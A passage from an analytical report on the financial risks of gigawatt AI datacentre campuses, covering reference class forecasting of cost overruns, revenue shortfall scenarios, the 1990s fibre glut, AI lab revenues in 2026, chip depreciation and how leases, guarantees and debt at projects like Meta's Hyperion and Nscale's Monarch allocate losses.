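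An assessor should also be suspicious of the uplift if dropping one project changes it a lot, if the projects measure their overruns from different baselines, or if prices have moved sharply since they were built. The recent jump in the cost of gas plants makes this last problem apply to fossil plants unless the developer has already fixed its prices. The person who picks the class may also have an interest in the result, so it helps to gather a wide pool of projects and set the rules for inclusion before looking at their overruns.

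A narrower reference class isn't always better. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more characteristics improved accuracy but left fewer projects and less reliable results. If the class is large enough, the assessor can test it by forecasting each project's cost from the others. About 80% of the projects should finish within the budgets that the method gives an 80% chance of being enough.

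Nobody has built a fusion power plant yet, so some researchers suggest estimating the overrun risk from unrelated projects that are similarly new and complex. The same approach might suit a gigawatt campus, with chip factories or gas export terminals as the comparison.

### The dispute over the method

Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and several colleagues, who study construction and project management, dispute both the theory behind reference class forecasting and its use. They attribute overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the ordinary limits of forecasting. They point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that Kahneman and Tversky's experiments tested individuals, whereas teams budget large projects. Flyvbjerg replies, as section 1 explains, that honest error alone would not keep estimates so persistently low.

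Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question open, although one of them, Jeffrey Pinto, is also among the critics. They describe one study that found no optimism in its cost estimates and attributed the overruns to strategic misrepresentation instead, without direct evidence. Ika, Love and Pinto now argue that bias and error both contribute.

If similar projects have consistently cost 30% more than planned, adding 30% will improve the estimate whatever caused the overruns, provided the same causes still apply.

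The choice of baseline matters more. Love's side would count from the award of the construction contract, when the design is more settled and overruns look much smaller. Flyvbjerg counts from the decision to build, as section 1 recommends. Park notes that much of the cost increase happens during planning, before Park's own data begin. Saline Township's overrun is about 30%, but it would be zero so far if counted from the April 2026 financing. Either baseline can produce a sound forecast if the assessor applies the uplift to an estimate made at the same stage as those in the reference class. The research examined in the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* gives separate rates for different approval stages.

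The critics also say that many overruns come from late changes in scope or rising material prices, which no estimator could have budgeted for. Flyvbjerg's side answers that such changes are common, so a good budget should allow for them. Flyvbjerg is more persuasive here, since the investor pays for an overrun whether or not anyone could have predicted it. But if the projects in the class grew because their owners chose to build more, their overruns will be a poor guide to a campus with a fixed design.

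Planners may also add an uplift to a budget that already contains a reserve, which is why Love and colleagues call the method a "contingency on a contingency". Suppose the $18 billion for buildings and generation includes a 10% reserve. Without it the estimate is $16.4 billion, and a 40% uplift raises that to $22.9 billion. The company then needs $4.9 billion more than it budgeted, instead of $7.2 billion. The lower figure is right only if overruns in the reference class were also measured against estimates without reserves. Arup applied its uplifts to Edinburgh's estimate without the reserve, whereas Park measured overruns against budgets that included one.

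A sponsor can also defeat the method by cutting its first estimate. If it expects a 40% uplift and wants the budget to stay at $18 billion, it can submit $12.9 billion. Kahneman told Park that the method could still counter deliberate underestimates if an independent body carried out the check. Flyvbjerg is more doubtful unless sponsors also bear the cost of being wrong. Comparing the estimate with published costs per megawatt helps because it doesn't depend on the sponsor's honesty.

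For projects with fat-tailed cost overruns, no affordable uplift covers the worst cases. Flyvbjerg has suggested reducing the risk of those cases directly, which a campus developer could do with fixed-price contracts or a second source of power. Pinto objects that nobody knows how much each of these measures should reduce the uplift.

A large reserve may also tempt managers and contractors to spend it. Flyvbjerg recommends tight contracts and strict cost control alongside any uplift. A lender can also withhold the extra $7.2 billion and release money only when the developer shows that a specific cost has risen.

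## Testing whether revenue could fall short

A campus can open on time and on budget and still lose money if customers buy less computing than the owner forecast or pay less for it. Such a benefit shortfall often does more harm than an overrun, because it recurs every year and usually appears after the owner has spent the money. An overrun adds to the cost once, and an owner who sees it coming during construction can cancel a later phase.

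### The revenue a campus needs

An owner breaks even when revenue covers four costs:

Annual revenue = depreciation + return on capital + power + upkeep

Depreciation spreads the equipment's purchase price over its useful life. The return on capital is what lenders and shareholders expect to earn on their money, and upkeep covers staff, repairs and insurance.

The $50 billion campus from section 5 consists of $32 billion of chips and $18 billion of buildings and generation. Writing off the chips over six years costs $5.3 billion a year, and writing off the rest over 20 years costs $0.9 billion a year. An 8% return on the whole investment adds $4 billion. If the site draws 1 GW on average, it uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which cost $0.6 billion at $70 each. The campus therefore needs about $10.8 billion of revenue a year, before staff and maintenance.

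Two of these figures are somewhat high. A price of $70 normally covers the power station as well as the fuel, so it double-counts part of the cost of the campus's own $3 billion plant, adding roughly $0.4 billion a year. The total also includes a return on the full $50 billion, which is right only for the first year. Equal annual payments covering both the purchase price and the return would bring the total down to about $9.4 billion.

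Revenue is easier to compare with rental contracts when expressed as a price per hour. The campus would hold about 500,000 graphics processors if filled with the racks described in section 1. Each processor would have to earn about $2.50 per hour of use if customers used them all the time, and about $4 if customers used them 60% of the time.

The next table assumes the campus sets prices to earn exactly $10.8 billion at full use, and one or two things then go wrong. At 60% use, the power bill falls in proportion.

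| Case | Revenue | Depreciation and power | Return on the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $10.8bn | $6.8bn | 8.0% |
| Buildings and generation cost 40% more | $10.8bn | $7.2bn | 6.4% |
| Prices are 10% lower | $9.8bn | $6.8bn | 5.8% |
| Chips last four years instead of six | $10.8bn | $9.5bn | 2.7% |
| Customers use 60% of the capacity | $6.5bn | $6.6bn | −0.2% |
| 60% use and a four-year chip life | $6.5bn | $9.3bn | −5.5% |

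A 10% fall in prices costs the owner more than a 40% overrun on the buildings and generation. At 60% use, revenue falls slightly short of depreciation and power, so investors earn nothing. The owner is then $4.1 billion a year short of what it needs. Over six years, that shortfall has a present value of about $19 billion, compared with $7.2 billion for the overrun. A four-year chip life raises the break-even revenue to $13.5 billion. Low use and low prices also tend to occur together, since owners cut prices to fill idle chips.

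### How far rail lines and dams fell short

Researchers have studied demand forecasts most closely for transport. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared first-year traffic with the forecast used in deciding to build for 210 projects in 14 countries. Traffic on the 27 rail projects averaged 39.5% below forecast. The researchers prefer a figure of 51.4%, which excludes two German lines as statistical outliers. Those two had by far the best results, but an assessor can't know in advance that a project won't be like them, so 39.5% is the fairer average. A shortfall of that size would put the campus almost exactly in the 60% row of the table.

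Road forecasts were more accurate, and their errors went in both directions. Traffic on the 183 road projects was 9.5% above forecast on average, and half of the forecasts missed by more than 20%. Ordinary uncertainty could produce that pattern, but it can't easily explain rail, where more than nine in ten forecasts were too high. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that rail promoters inflate forecasts because they have to compete harder for public money. Deliberately slanted forecasts were the second most common explanation the team collected for the rail errors, but not a main one for roads. These explanations came from project managers and other researchers, so they are opinions about motives rather than proof.

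As with cost estimates, a developer has more reason than a hyperscaler to slant its revenue forecast, so its errors are more likely to resemble those in rail forecasts. Some rail lines gain passengers after a slow first year, but a campus has less time to recover from a slow start because its chips lose value fastest early on.

Recent trends can also mislead forecasters. Danish road traffic fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and planners built the fall into their models. Traffic then boomed, and the average forecast error grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade.

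The evidence on dams is thinner. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should we build more large dams?*, studied 245 dams, mainly for cost and delay. They had figures on benefits for only 84 hydroelectric dams, where benefits fell 11% short on average. Planners typically expected a dam's benefits to be worth 1.4 times its cost, and nearly half the dams used up that margin through cost overruns alone. With benefits 11% lower, the ratio drops to about 1.25, so a 25% overrun is enough to wipe out the gain, and the median overrun was 27%.

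### The fibre glut of the late 1990s

Telecom fibre is the closest precedent for a private, debt-financed bet on fast-growing demand for computing. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies laid 100 million miles of optical fibre around the world in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, and that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (January 2002) also gave an estimate that 95% was unused.

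That percentage overstates the waste, because digging up a street costs far more than the fibre, so it makes sense to lay spare strands. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) gives a better measure by comparing growth in capacity with growth in demand. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American companies increased their long-distance fibre mileage about fivefold, and new equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much data. Total capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

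The forecasters made two mistakes. They believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold increase every year. This had been true for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, shows that traffic had since gone back to doubling about once a year, and that public data had always pointed to slower growth. They also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, although in 1997 the internet used only 10% of long-distance capacity. Private data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. Four years at those rates gives:

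Growth in demand = (0.10 × 2⁴) + (0.45 × 1.4⁴) + (0.45 × 1.1⁴) ≈ 4

Anyone with the 1997 figures could have done this calculation and got the right answer. A forecast for AI computing should likewise use separate growth rates for chatbots, coding agents, model training and ordinary cloud work, and weight each rate by that category's current size.

Bandwidth prices collapsed long before most of the builders had paid off their debts. A ten-year contract for one type of line fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million about two years later. *Bandwidth price collapse* (Beckert, 2002) reports that by August 2002 prices had dropped by more than 90% on most routes, and some owners were selling capacity for 99% less than the price when they built it. Bankruptcies made things worse for the surviving companies, because a buyer could get a failed network for a tenth of its construction cost and undercut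 everyone else. Someone who bought the $50 billion campus for $5 billion could break even on about $1.6 billion of revenue a year, 85% less than the original owner needed.

The market took four or five years to steady. In November 2005 the research firm TeleGeography asked whether prices had reached the bottom (Miller, *Level 3-Wiltel*, 2005). The following year it said that growing demand had used up much of the unsold capacity, according to TechNewsWorld's *Bandwidth Glut a Thing of the Past*. But the price of carrying a given amount of data never recovered. DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* records a fall every year since 1998 in American prices for internet transit, the service of carrying traffic to the rest of the internet. Across major cities worldwide, transit prices fell 17% a year between 2023 and 2026, according to TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing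 in 2026* (2026).

Much of the fibre laid during the telecom boom may never have been used, because manufacturers brought out better fibre and some companies pushed that through the empty pipes left over from the boom. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) gives the low use of the original fibre as an impression from talking to people in the industry, and asks for better data. If AI follows the same course, the buildings and power connections will keep some of their value, as the pipes did, but the chips, which make up most of the cost, will be superseded, as the fibre was.

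Today's boom differs in two ways that favour the builders. Profitable companies with large cash flows are making much of the investment, and AI systems already have paying users, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. The cash-flow advantage is shrinking, because the hyperscalers' spending is about to exceed their operating cash flow (section 1). The advantage of having paying users needs checking against actual revenue.

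### AI revenue in late 2026

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Annualised revenue, or run rate, extends a short period's sales to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says OpenAI adds its subscription income to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a few busy weeks can raise the figure. The company had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters.

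Anthropic's figures are firmer because they come from the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, and most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of data its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Four quarters at that level would bring in about $68 billion. Growth had slowed, though, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

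Anthropic and OpenAI together take in roughly $118 billion a year. If they spent all of it on computing, they could support about 11 campuses like the one in the example. Van Nieuwerburgh projects 183 GW in the United States by 2032. Converted to server power, that capacity would need about $1.65 trillion a year at the same break-even rate. That is 14 times the two labs' revenue, and reaching it in six years would take growth of about 55% a year. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than that, while OpenAI's was flat for two months. The labs don't have to cover the full amount, since hyperscalers also use their datacentres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services.

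OpenAI's pause is weak evidence that demand for AI is running out. Early testers disliked its latest model, GPT-6.2, and Google's newest model was taking market share. Customers who leave OpenAI for a rival still need computing, though possibly in a different datacentre. The pause matters far more to the owner of a campus that depends on OpenAI alone.

Growth in cloud sales and long order backlogs, often cited as further proof of demand, partly count the same money again. A backlog consists of contracts that customers have signed but not yet paid for. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing, and its suppliers can count much of this in their backlogs. The commitment equals 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the safety of these orders depends on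 the forecast that Anthropic will keep growing quickly.

Vacancy rates have a similar weakness. Even a 1.4% rate shows only that tenants have leased nearly all the space, and a tenant can lease a hall years before it has enough customers to fill it. The vacancy rate doesn't include that unused capacity.

### Revenue that suppliers pay for

Some of the money in the industry comes from suppliers rather than users. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI labs that buy computing from them. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue and buys more chips, so the chipmaker reports revenue too, even though no customer outside these three companies has paid for anything.

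Chip sales show how large circular funding could be. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's datacentre revenue was $75.2 billion in a single quarter in early 2026. At that rate, it would earn about $300 billion a year, two and a half times the two labs' combined revenue. Much of the difference comes from hyperscalers buying chips for their own services, so it doesn't measure circular funding, but it does make chip sales a poor guide to what end users pay for AI.

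Some telecom carriers went further, swapping capacity they didn't need with one another and booking the deals as revenue. On the last day of the third quarter of 2001, Enron and Qwest agreed a swap worth more than $500 million. Its main asset was unused fibre between Salt Lake City and New Orleans, a route on which both already had plenty. Unlike those carriers, a lab that spends a supplier's investment on computing uses what it buys, but it may stop paying when the investment stops.

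An assessor can test whether revenue could fall short by estimating how much of a lab's spending its customers could cover. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Even if its revenue for the year had been $50 billion, customers would have paid for little more than half of its spending, and investors and savings would have covered the rest. Forlini reports that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, so its customers covered about 97% of its operating costs. A lease with Anthropic therefore depends much more on customer demand than one with OpenAI, as long as Anthropic's new commitments don't grow faster than its sales.

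### How long the chips earn their cost

The argument over chip life partly mixes up how long a chip is worth running with whether it earns back what it cost. A chip is worth running as long as it earns more than the cost of its power and upkeep. Power makes up less than 6% of the campus's break-even revenue, so the rent could fall by about 90% before the owner had a reason to switch the chips off. By that standard, a life of six years or more is quite plausible, but a chip can be in use for that long without earning back what it cost.

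The current computing shortage is one reason to expect AI chips to have a long useful life. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing, enough to swing it from a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million to a loss. When demand is that strong, owners can find customers for older chips and move them from training new models to less demanding work. More efficient software also lets an old chip do more.

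Chips could have a short useful life because manufacturers will sell better ones. The new racks described in Section 1 cost more than twice as much as the previous generation but deliver far more computing from the same power. Once enough of them are running, customers will pay less for an hour on older racks. Owners with limited power also have a reason to replace old chips early, because better chips could do more with the same electricity. Wang and Chen list uncertainty about useful life among the main risks for datacentre developers.

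Falling rents greatly reduce what the owner recovers, even if the chips last all six years. If rents stay constant, the chips have to earn the $6.9 billion a year worked out in section 5 to recover the $32 billion. If rents fall by 20% a year, an owner who starts at $6.9 billion recovers about $21 billion of it in today's money. To recover the full amount, the owner would have to earn $10.7 billion in the first year, because earnings would fall to $3.5 billion by the sixth.

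A six-year write-off is a reasonable central assumption while computing is scarce, but a poor one for a lender, who loses most if the shortage ends. Testing a four-year write-off as well takes almost no effort. It is even more useful to check how much the forecast assumes rents will fall each year, because a forecast that keeps them flat for six years is almost certainly wrong.

### Whether cheaper models raise demand

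Developers keep finding ways to get the same answer from a model with less computing. Whether this helps or hurts a campus depends on how customers respond:

Demand for computing = number of tasks × computing per task

If each task needs half as much computing, customers have to run more than twice as many tasks for total demand for computing to rise. Optimists expect this because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Anthropic's twelvefold growth came mostly from usage, which fits their view, but much of it may reflect better models and customers won from rivals.

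The history of the internet gives some support to both sides. Odlyzko studied a Swiss academic network's link to the United States, which was badly congested in late 1998. When the network tripled the link's capacity, traffic growth sped up briefly, then returned to its usual pace. Over almost five years, traffic grew 88% a year and capacity 165%, so the link became steadily emptier. New services generally took about a decade to spread. Extra capacity led to more use, but only as fast as people found things to do with it.

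Revenue may not rise even if use grows strongly. Internet traffic was doubling each year while network prices fell by 50% to 60% a year. Twice the traffic at half the price leaves revenue unchanged, and at 40% of the price revenue drops by a fifth. Efficient models could have the same effect on AI computing, because they increase the output of every installed chip, including competitors' chips. They will probably raise total computing use and lower what each chip earns. That would be good for customers and the companies that own the best models, but much less so for a campus whose only income is rent on chips it bought at 2026 prices.

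### Early signs of a shortfall

Annual accounts show a shortfall too late to be much use, and long leases can hide it for years. These signs should appear sooner.

| Sign | What to compare | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Falling rents for chips of one type | The rent on new contracts with the rent in the budget | Rents on old chips normally fall, so only a faster fall counts |
| Flat spending by existing customers | A lab's sales per customer over several quarters | Customers may have moved to a rival |
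| Tenants subletting space or reselling computing | Their asking price with what they pay | One tenant may simply have over-ordered |
| Promises to buy computing growing faster than sales | Total commitments with yearly revenue | A young company can grow into them |
| A lab failing to raise the money it wants | The target with the amount raised | Investors may object to the price, not the business |

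OpenAI shows at least two of these signs. Its customers haven't increased their spending, and it is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering both the amount and its valuation. Chip rents are the most useful sign for most campuses because they directly affect the owner's income. A lender can ask the borrower for the rent on every new contract and the share of hours that customers actually use.

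Share prices react fastest but are hard to interpret. On 4 December 2026, when the news about OpenAI's revenue came out, shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. Nvidia's chief executive had testified at a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so it is unclear how much of these falls reflected doubts about demand for AI.

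## Tracing who bears a loss under leases, loans and guarantees

When a campus costs too much, opens late or earns too little, the contracts determine who bears the loss. An assessor can trace it by asking who pays for construction overruns, who pays rent if the site is late, who can exit their contracts, and who holds the debt. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a good example because many of its terms are public.

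According to Fortune (2025), Hyperion belongs to a special-purpose vehicle owned 80% by funds that Blue Owl manages and 20% by Meta, the sole tenant. Investors hold $27.3 billion of bonds due in 2049. Lenders to such a vehicle can normally claim only its assets and whatever other companies have promised it in writing, so Meta's promises matter far more to them than its 20% stake.

### Who pays the builder for extra cost

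Under a fixed-price contract the builder pays for an overrun, and under a cost-plus contract the owner does. Suppose a builder expects to spend $10 billion and wants a fee of $0.5 billion, but the work costs $12 billion. With a fixed price of $10.5 billion, the builder loses $1.5 billion. With a cost-plus contract and the same fee, the owner pays $12.5 billion, which is $2 billion more than expected.

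| Contract | Owner pays | Builder's result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $10.5bn | $10.5bn | Loses $1.5bn |
| Cost-plus with a ceiling of $11bn | $11.0bn | Loses $1.0bn |
| Cost-plus without a ceiling | $12.5bn | Earns $0.5bn |

Builders charge more for a fixed-price contract because they take on the risk of overruns, and when work is plentiful they may refuse to offer one. Even under such a contract, the owner pays for changes it orders later, and often for steep rises in the price of named materials. The owner also usually buys the chips itself, and sometimes the transformers and generators, so the builder's price doesn't cover them.

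A fixed price protects a project's owners only up to the loss that the builder, or whoever guarantees the contract, can afford. Westinghouse agreed in 2015 to a fixed price for most of the work on the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, and filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Its parent company, Toshiba, paid the plant's owners about $3.7 billion under a guarantee, but the owners had to finish the reactors at their own expense.

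Lenders therefore often ask for a completion guarantee, a promise from the project's sponsor to finish the work or repay them. Meta has made a similar promise at Hyperion. It covers any cost beyond 105% of the budget, according to *Study* by the investment blogger findvalue23, which draws on material from the rating agency S&P. If the budget is the $26 billion that section 1 estimated for buildings and power connections, a 40% overrun would be $10.4 billion, of which the vehicle would pay the first $1.3 billion and Meta the other $9.1 billion.

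Converge Digest reports that Meta also manages the project. Meta therefore controls the spending and pays for most of any overrun, which gives it a reason to set a realistic budget. Its promise doesn't cover the gas plants that the utility Entergy is building for the campus, which are financed separately.

### Who pays rent if the site is late

Interest on Hyperion's bonds is about $1.8 billion a year. The project's reported cost was about $30 billion, which leaves roughly $2.7 billion of owners' money to absorb losses before bondholders do. If a one-year delay meant no rent, interest would use up about two-thirds of that money.

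Meta has also taken on the risk of delay. If construction is late, findvalue23 writes, Meta still pays the full rent and gets credits that it recovers gradually through lower rent later. Bondholders therefore get paid on time, while Meta pays for buildings it can't yet use. The credits reduce the vehicle's income in later years, so a lender should check that the reduced rent still covers the debt payments.

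Few developers get such generous terms. Many AI leases and computing contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, but the obligation usually starts only when the owner delivers. These contracts therefore protect the owner against weak demand but not against delay. If the tenant can also charge penalties, a late developer loses rent and pays damages. At the $5 million a day that some tenants now demand, the damages alone would be $1.8 billion a year, as much as Hyperion's interest.

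### Who can leave

Meta's leases at Hyperion have a four-year initial term with options to extend, according to Meta's announcement, whereas Bisnow notes that leases on this scale typically last at least ten years. If the leases begin in 2029, Meta can first leave in 2033, when the bonds will still have 16 years to run.

To make up for this, Meta gave the vehicle a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain conditions are met, it makes a capped cash payment based on what the campus is then worth.

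If each extension also lasts four years, Meta would decide whether to stay in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. The guarantee would expire at about the time of the last decision. If Meta stayed in 2045, it would pay rent until the bonds mature. If it left then, the lenders' protection would depend on whether the exact wording of the guarantee still covered a departure on that date.

Contracts commonly also let a tenant leave if the site misses a final deadline, if service fails for too long or if the owner becomes insolvent. These rights matter most before a campus opens, when the owner has debt but no income.

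### Who holds the debt

PIMCO and other bond investors bought Hyperion's debt in a private sale. Fortune reports that BlackRock took more than $3 billion of it. Both firms invest mainly for clients, so a loss would fall on pension funds, insurers and savers.

The difference between the project's cost and the bonds, roughly $2.7 billion or 9% of the cost, is a better guide to how much of the owners' money could be lost before the lenders' than the cash Blue Owl's funds contributed. Converge Digest reports that this contribution was $7 billion, and that Meta received a one-time payment of $3 billion after putting in land and unfinished buildings. The $7 billion overstates the owners' money at risk because, according to Meta's announcement, debt funded part of the capital Blue Owl raised.

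S&P rated the Hyperion bonds A+, one step below Meta itself. They pay 6.58%, while Meta's own bonds due in 2053 yield 5.44%. On $27.3 billion, the difference comes to about $310 million a year. findvalue23 estimates that Meta will pay about $6.5 billion extra over 24 years, which is probably too high because it assumes that the whole debt stays outstanding until the end. In return, Meta gets the right to leave and keeps the project largely off its balance sheet, according to *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* in Data Center Frontier. The higher yield pays investors for a small risk that Meta's promises won't cover everything, and for holding bonds that are harder to sell.

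### A worked failure

Suppose a vehicle has spent $30 billion, $3 billion from its owners and $27 billion from lenders. The tenant leaves, and the campus is then worth $18 billion, a loss of $12 billion. Owners are paid last when the vehicle sells its assets, so they lose their whole $3 billion. The lenders and the guarantor share the other $9 billion.

How they share it depends on two numbers in the guarantee, the value that the tenant has promised and the cap on its payment:

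Guarantee payment = the smaller of (promised value − market value) and the cap

| Promised value | Cap | Guarantor pays | Lenders lose | Owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | – | – | $9bn | $3bn |
| $27bn | $5bn | $5bn | $4bn | $3bn |
| $24bn | $9bn | $6bn | $3bn | $3bn |
| $27bn | $9bn | $9bn | – | $3bn |
| $30bn | $12bn | $12bn | – | – |

Without a guarantee, the lenders lose a third of their money. A guarantee with a high cap isn't enough to protect them if the promised value is too low. For example, a guarantee capped at $9 billion can pay only $6 billion. An assessor therefore needs to know both the cap and the promised value.

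The example assumes the vehicle hasn't repaid any debt. If Hyperion's vehicle repaid $27 billion in equal yearly payments from 2029 to 2049, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year. It would still owe about $24 billion in 2033, $20 billion in 2037, $15 billion in 2041 and $8 billion in 2045. Lenders are most exposed at the first renewal, in 2033. If the campus were worth $18 billion then, they would be $6 billion short without a guarantee.

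A guarantee can repay lenders without giving the tenant much reason to stay. If Meta left in 2033, covering that $6 billion would cost it less than paying about $10 billion in rent for another four years. Meta would probably still renew if it had a reasonable use for the campus, but lenders shouldn't count on the guarantee to keep it there.

A value of $18 billion may also be too optimistic. Some failed telecom networks sold for a tenth of their construction cost (section 6). At that price, the campus would fetch $3 billion, and lenders and the guarantor would have to share a loss of $24 billion. Its buildings and power connections should fetch more than $3 billion, but a tenant is most likely to leave when demand for computing is weak, which is also when a replacement is hardest to find.

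### How the borrower changes the loss

If a hyperscaler builds with its own cash, its shareholders bear the whole loss. A $12 billion loss, about 9% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, would be painful but would hardly threaten its lenders. A hyperscaler can also use the buildings and chips for other purposes.

Neoclouds often borrow against the chips themselves, so their lenders depend on the chips' resale value. Suppose a neocloud borrows $24 billion to buy chips for $32 billion and repays $4.8 billion a year. After two years it owes $14.4 billion. If the chips have lost 20% of their value each year, they are worth $20.5 billion, which covers the loan. If they have lost 40% a year, they are worth $11.5 billion, and the lenders would be $2.9 billion short if the company failed. Fast repayment is the lenders' main protection, so an assessor should compare the repayment schedule with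 a pessimistic forecast of chip prices.

A developer that relies on a single AI lab has a long lease, but the lab might fail before the lease ends. In an American bankruptcy, a tenant can reject its lease, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth. A 15-year lease at $1.5 billion a year totals $22.5 billion in rent. If the lab went bankrupt on the first day and rejected the lease, the landlord could claim roughly $3.4 billion of future rent and would probably recover only part of it.

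A stronger company between the developer and the lab can take on much of this risk. At Saline Township, the developer's tenant is Oracle rather than OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would normally still owe the rent, so Oracle's shareholders and lenders would bear the loss first. Saline's bonds pay almost a percentage point more interest than Hyperion's. Some of the gap may reflect changes in market interest rates between the two sales, but lenders also appear to trust Oracle's promise less than Meta's.

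### Nscale's contract with Anthropic

Nscale, a British neocloud, has contracts that give lenders much less protection than Hyperion's. In August 2026 it signed four six-year agreements, worth up to $44.6 billion, to supply Anthropic with about 460 MW of computing at its Monarch campus in West Virginia. Nscale would have to raise at least $30 billion to build the site, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年* (2026).

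Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to secure financing or get the project running on time. Payments also depend on delivery and service availability, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Under one of the agreements, Anthropic owes nothing until it accepts a block of capacity. Nscale therefore bears the cost of a delay, while at Hyperion the tenant does.

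Lenders want Nscale to have a firm customer before they commit money, but the customer can leave if the money doesn't arrive. When Nscale filed to go public in September, it had no binding financing commitments for the Anthropic work.

If Nscale can build the site, the contract is valuable, but its margin is thin. At the full amount, Anthropic would pay about $7.4 billion a year. If Nscale borrowed $30 billion at 10% and repaid it over the six years, it would owe $6.9 billion a year, and electricity would cost about $0.3 billion at the price used in section 6. That leaves less than $0.3 billion for staff and repairs. One month without payments would cost more than $0.6 billion and wipe out two years' margin. Nscale would own the buildings free of debt at the end, so lenders might agree to slower repayment, but they would then depend on finding a customer for the site after Anthropic's contract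 ends.

Nscale has little money of its own to absorb a setback. It lost $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Its debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion three months later. According to Eastmoney, Nscale hoped its share sale would value it at more than $30 billion, but investors suggested $16–19 billion, and it has postponed the sale to 2027. The sale would have covered only a small part of the bill anyway, as Nscale was seeking up to $3 billion, according to a report cited in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026).

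Nvidia would lose in several ways if Nscale failed, because it sells Nscale chips, owns shares in it and has committed $2 billion to notes that can convert into more shares. Nscale has agreed to take a stake in one of its own customers, the robot maker Figure AI. These links make it harder to tell how much of Nscale's business comes from independent demand.

The headline value of Nscale's contracts is a poor guide to how safe they are. In September Nscale reported $103.4 billion of active and contracted commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for up to $88.4 billion of that. By November the total had reached $105.8 billion, but only about $6.4 billion of it, or 6%, came from active contracts. The total rose even though Microsoft had cancelled a datacentre project with Nscale in Britain in the meantime (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator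 Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*).

Anthropic probably won't want to leave the contract while computing capacity is scarce. In October it was reportedly discussing a second deal of similar size with Nscale. But if demand weakened, a missed deadline would give it a cheap way out of a contract it no longer needed. Lenders to Monarch should therefore find out when those deadlines fall and whether Anthropic would agree to extend them.

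### Why lenders think strong tenants make the debt safe

Lenders to a campus like Hyperion argue that they are in effect lending to the tenant. The tenant's rent repays the bonds, and the tenant has huge cash flows and has promised to cover most construction risks. In the lenders' view, the resale value of a building in rural Louisiana therefore hardly matters.

Credit ratings support this argument for Hyperion. GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* reports that S&P rated 70 slices of datacentre asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from datacentre rents, between 2020 and 2025. S&P gave 42 of them an A−, 12 an A and none a higher rating. Hyperion's A+ is better than all of these, presumably because of Meta's promises. Meta could also afford to keep those promises, since the $9 billion payment in the worked example is about 6% of its planned capital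 spending for 2026.

Other agencies give higher ratings than S&P. Morningstar DBRS gave the top rating, AAA, to a deal by the developer Compass in October 2025. Borrowers generally choose which agencies rate their bonds and pay for the ratings, so an assessor should check for an S&P rating and, if there isn't one, ask why.

The lenders' argument is strong where a highly rated tenant has promised to pay for the whole period of the debt. It is weaker at Hyperion than in a deal with a 20-year lease, because Meta can leave after four years and the lenders would then depend on a capped payment. It doesn't apply to Nscale before the Monarch campus opens, since Anthropic owes nothing until it receives a service. Even a strong tenant can fail over two decades, and lenders who own bonds from several of its campuses would then lose on all of them at once.

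### What outsiders can't see

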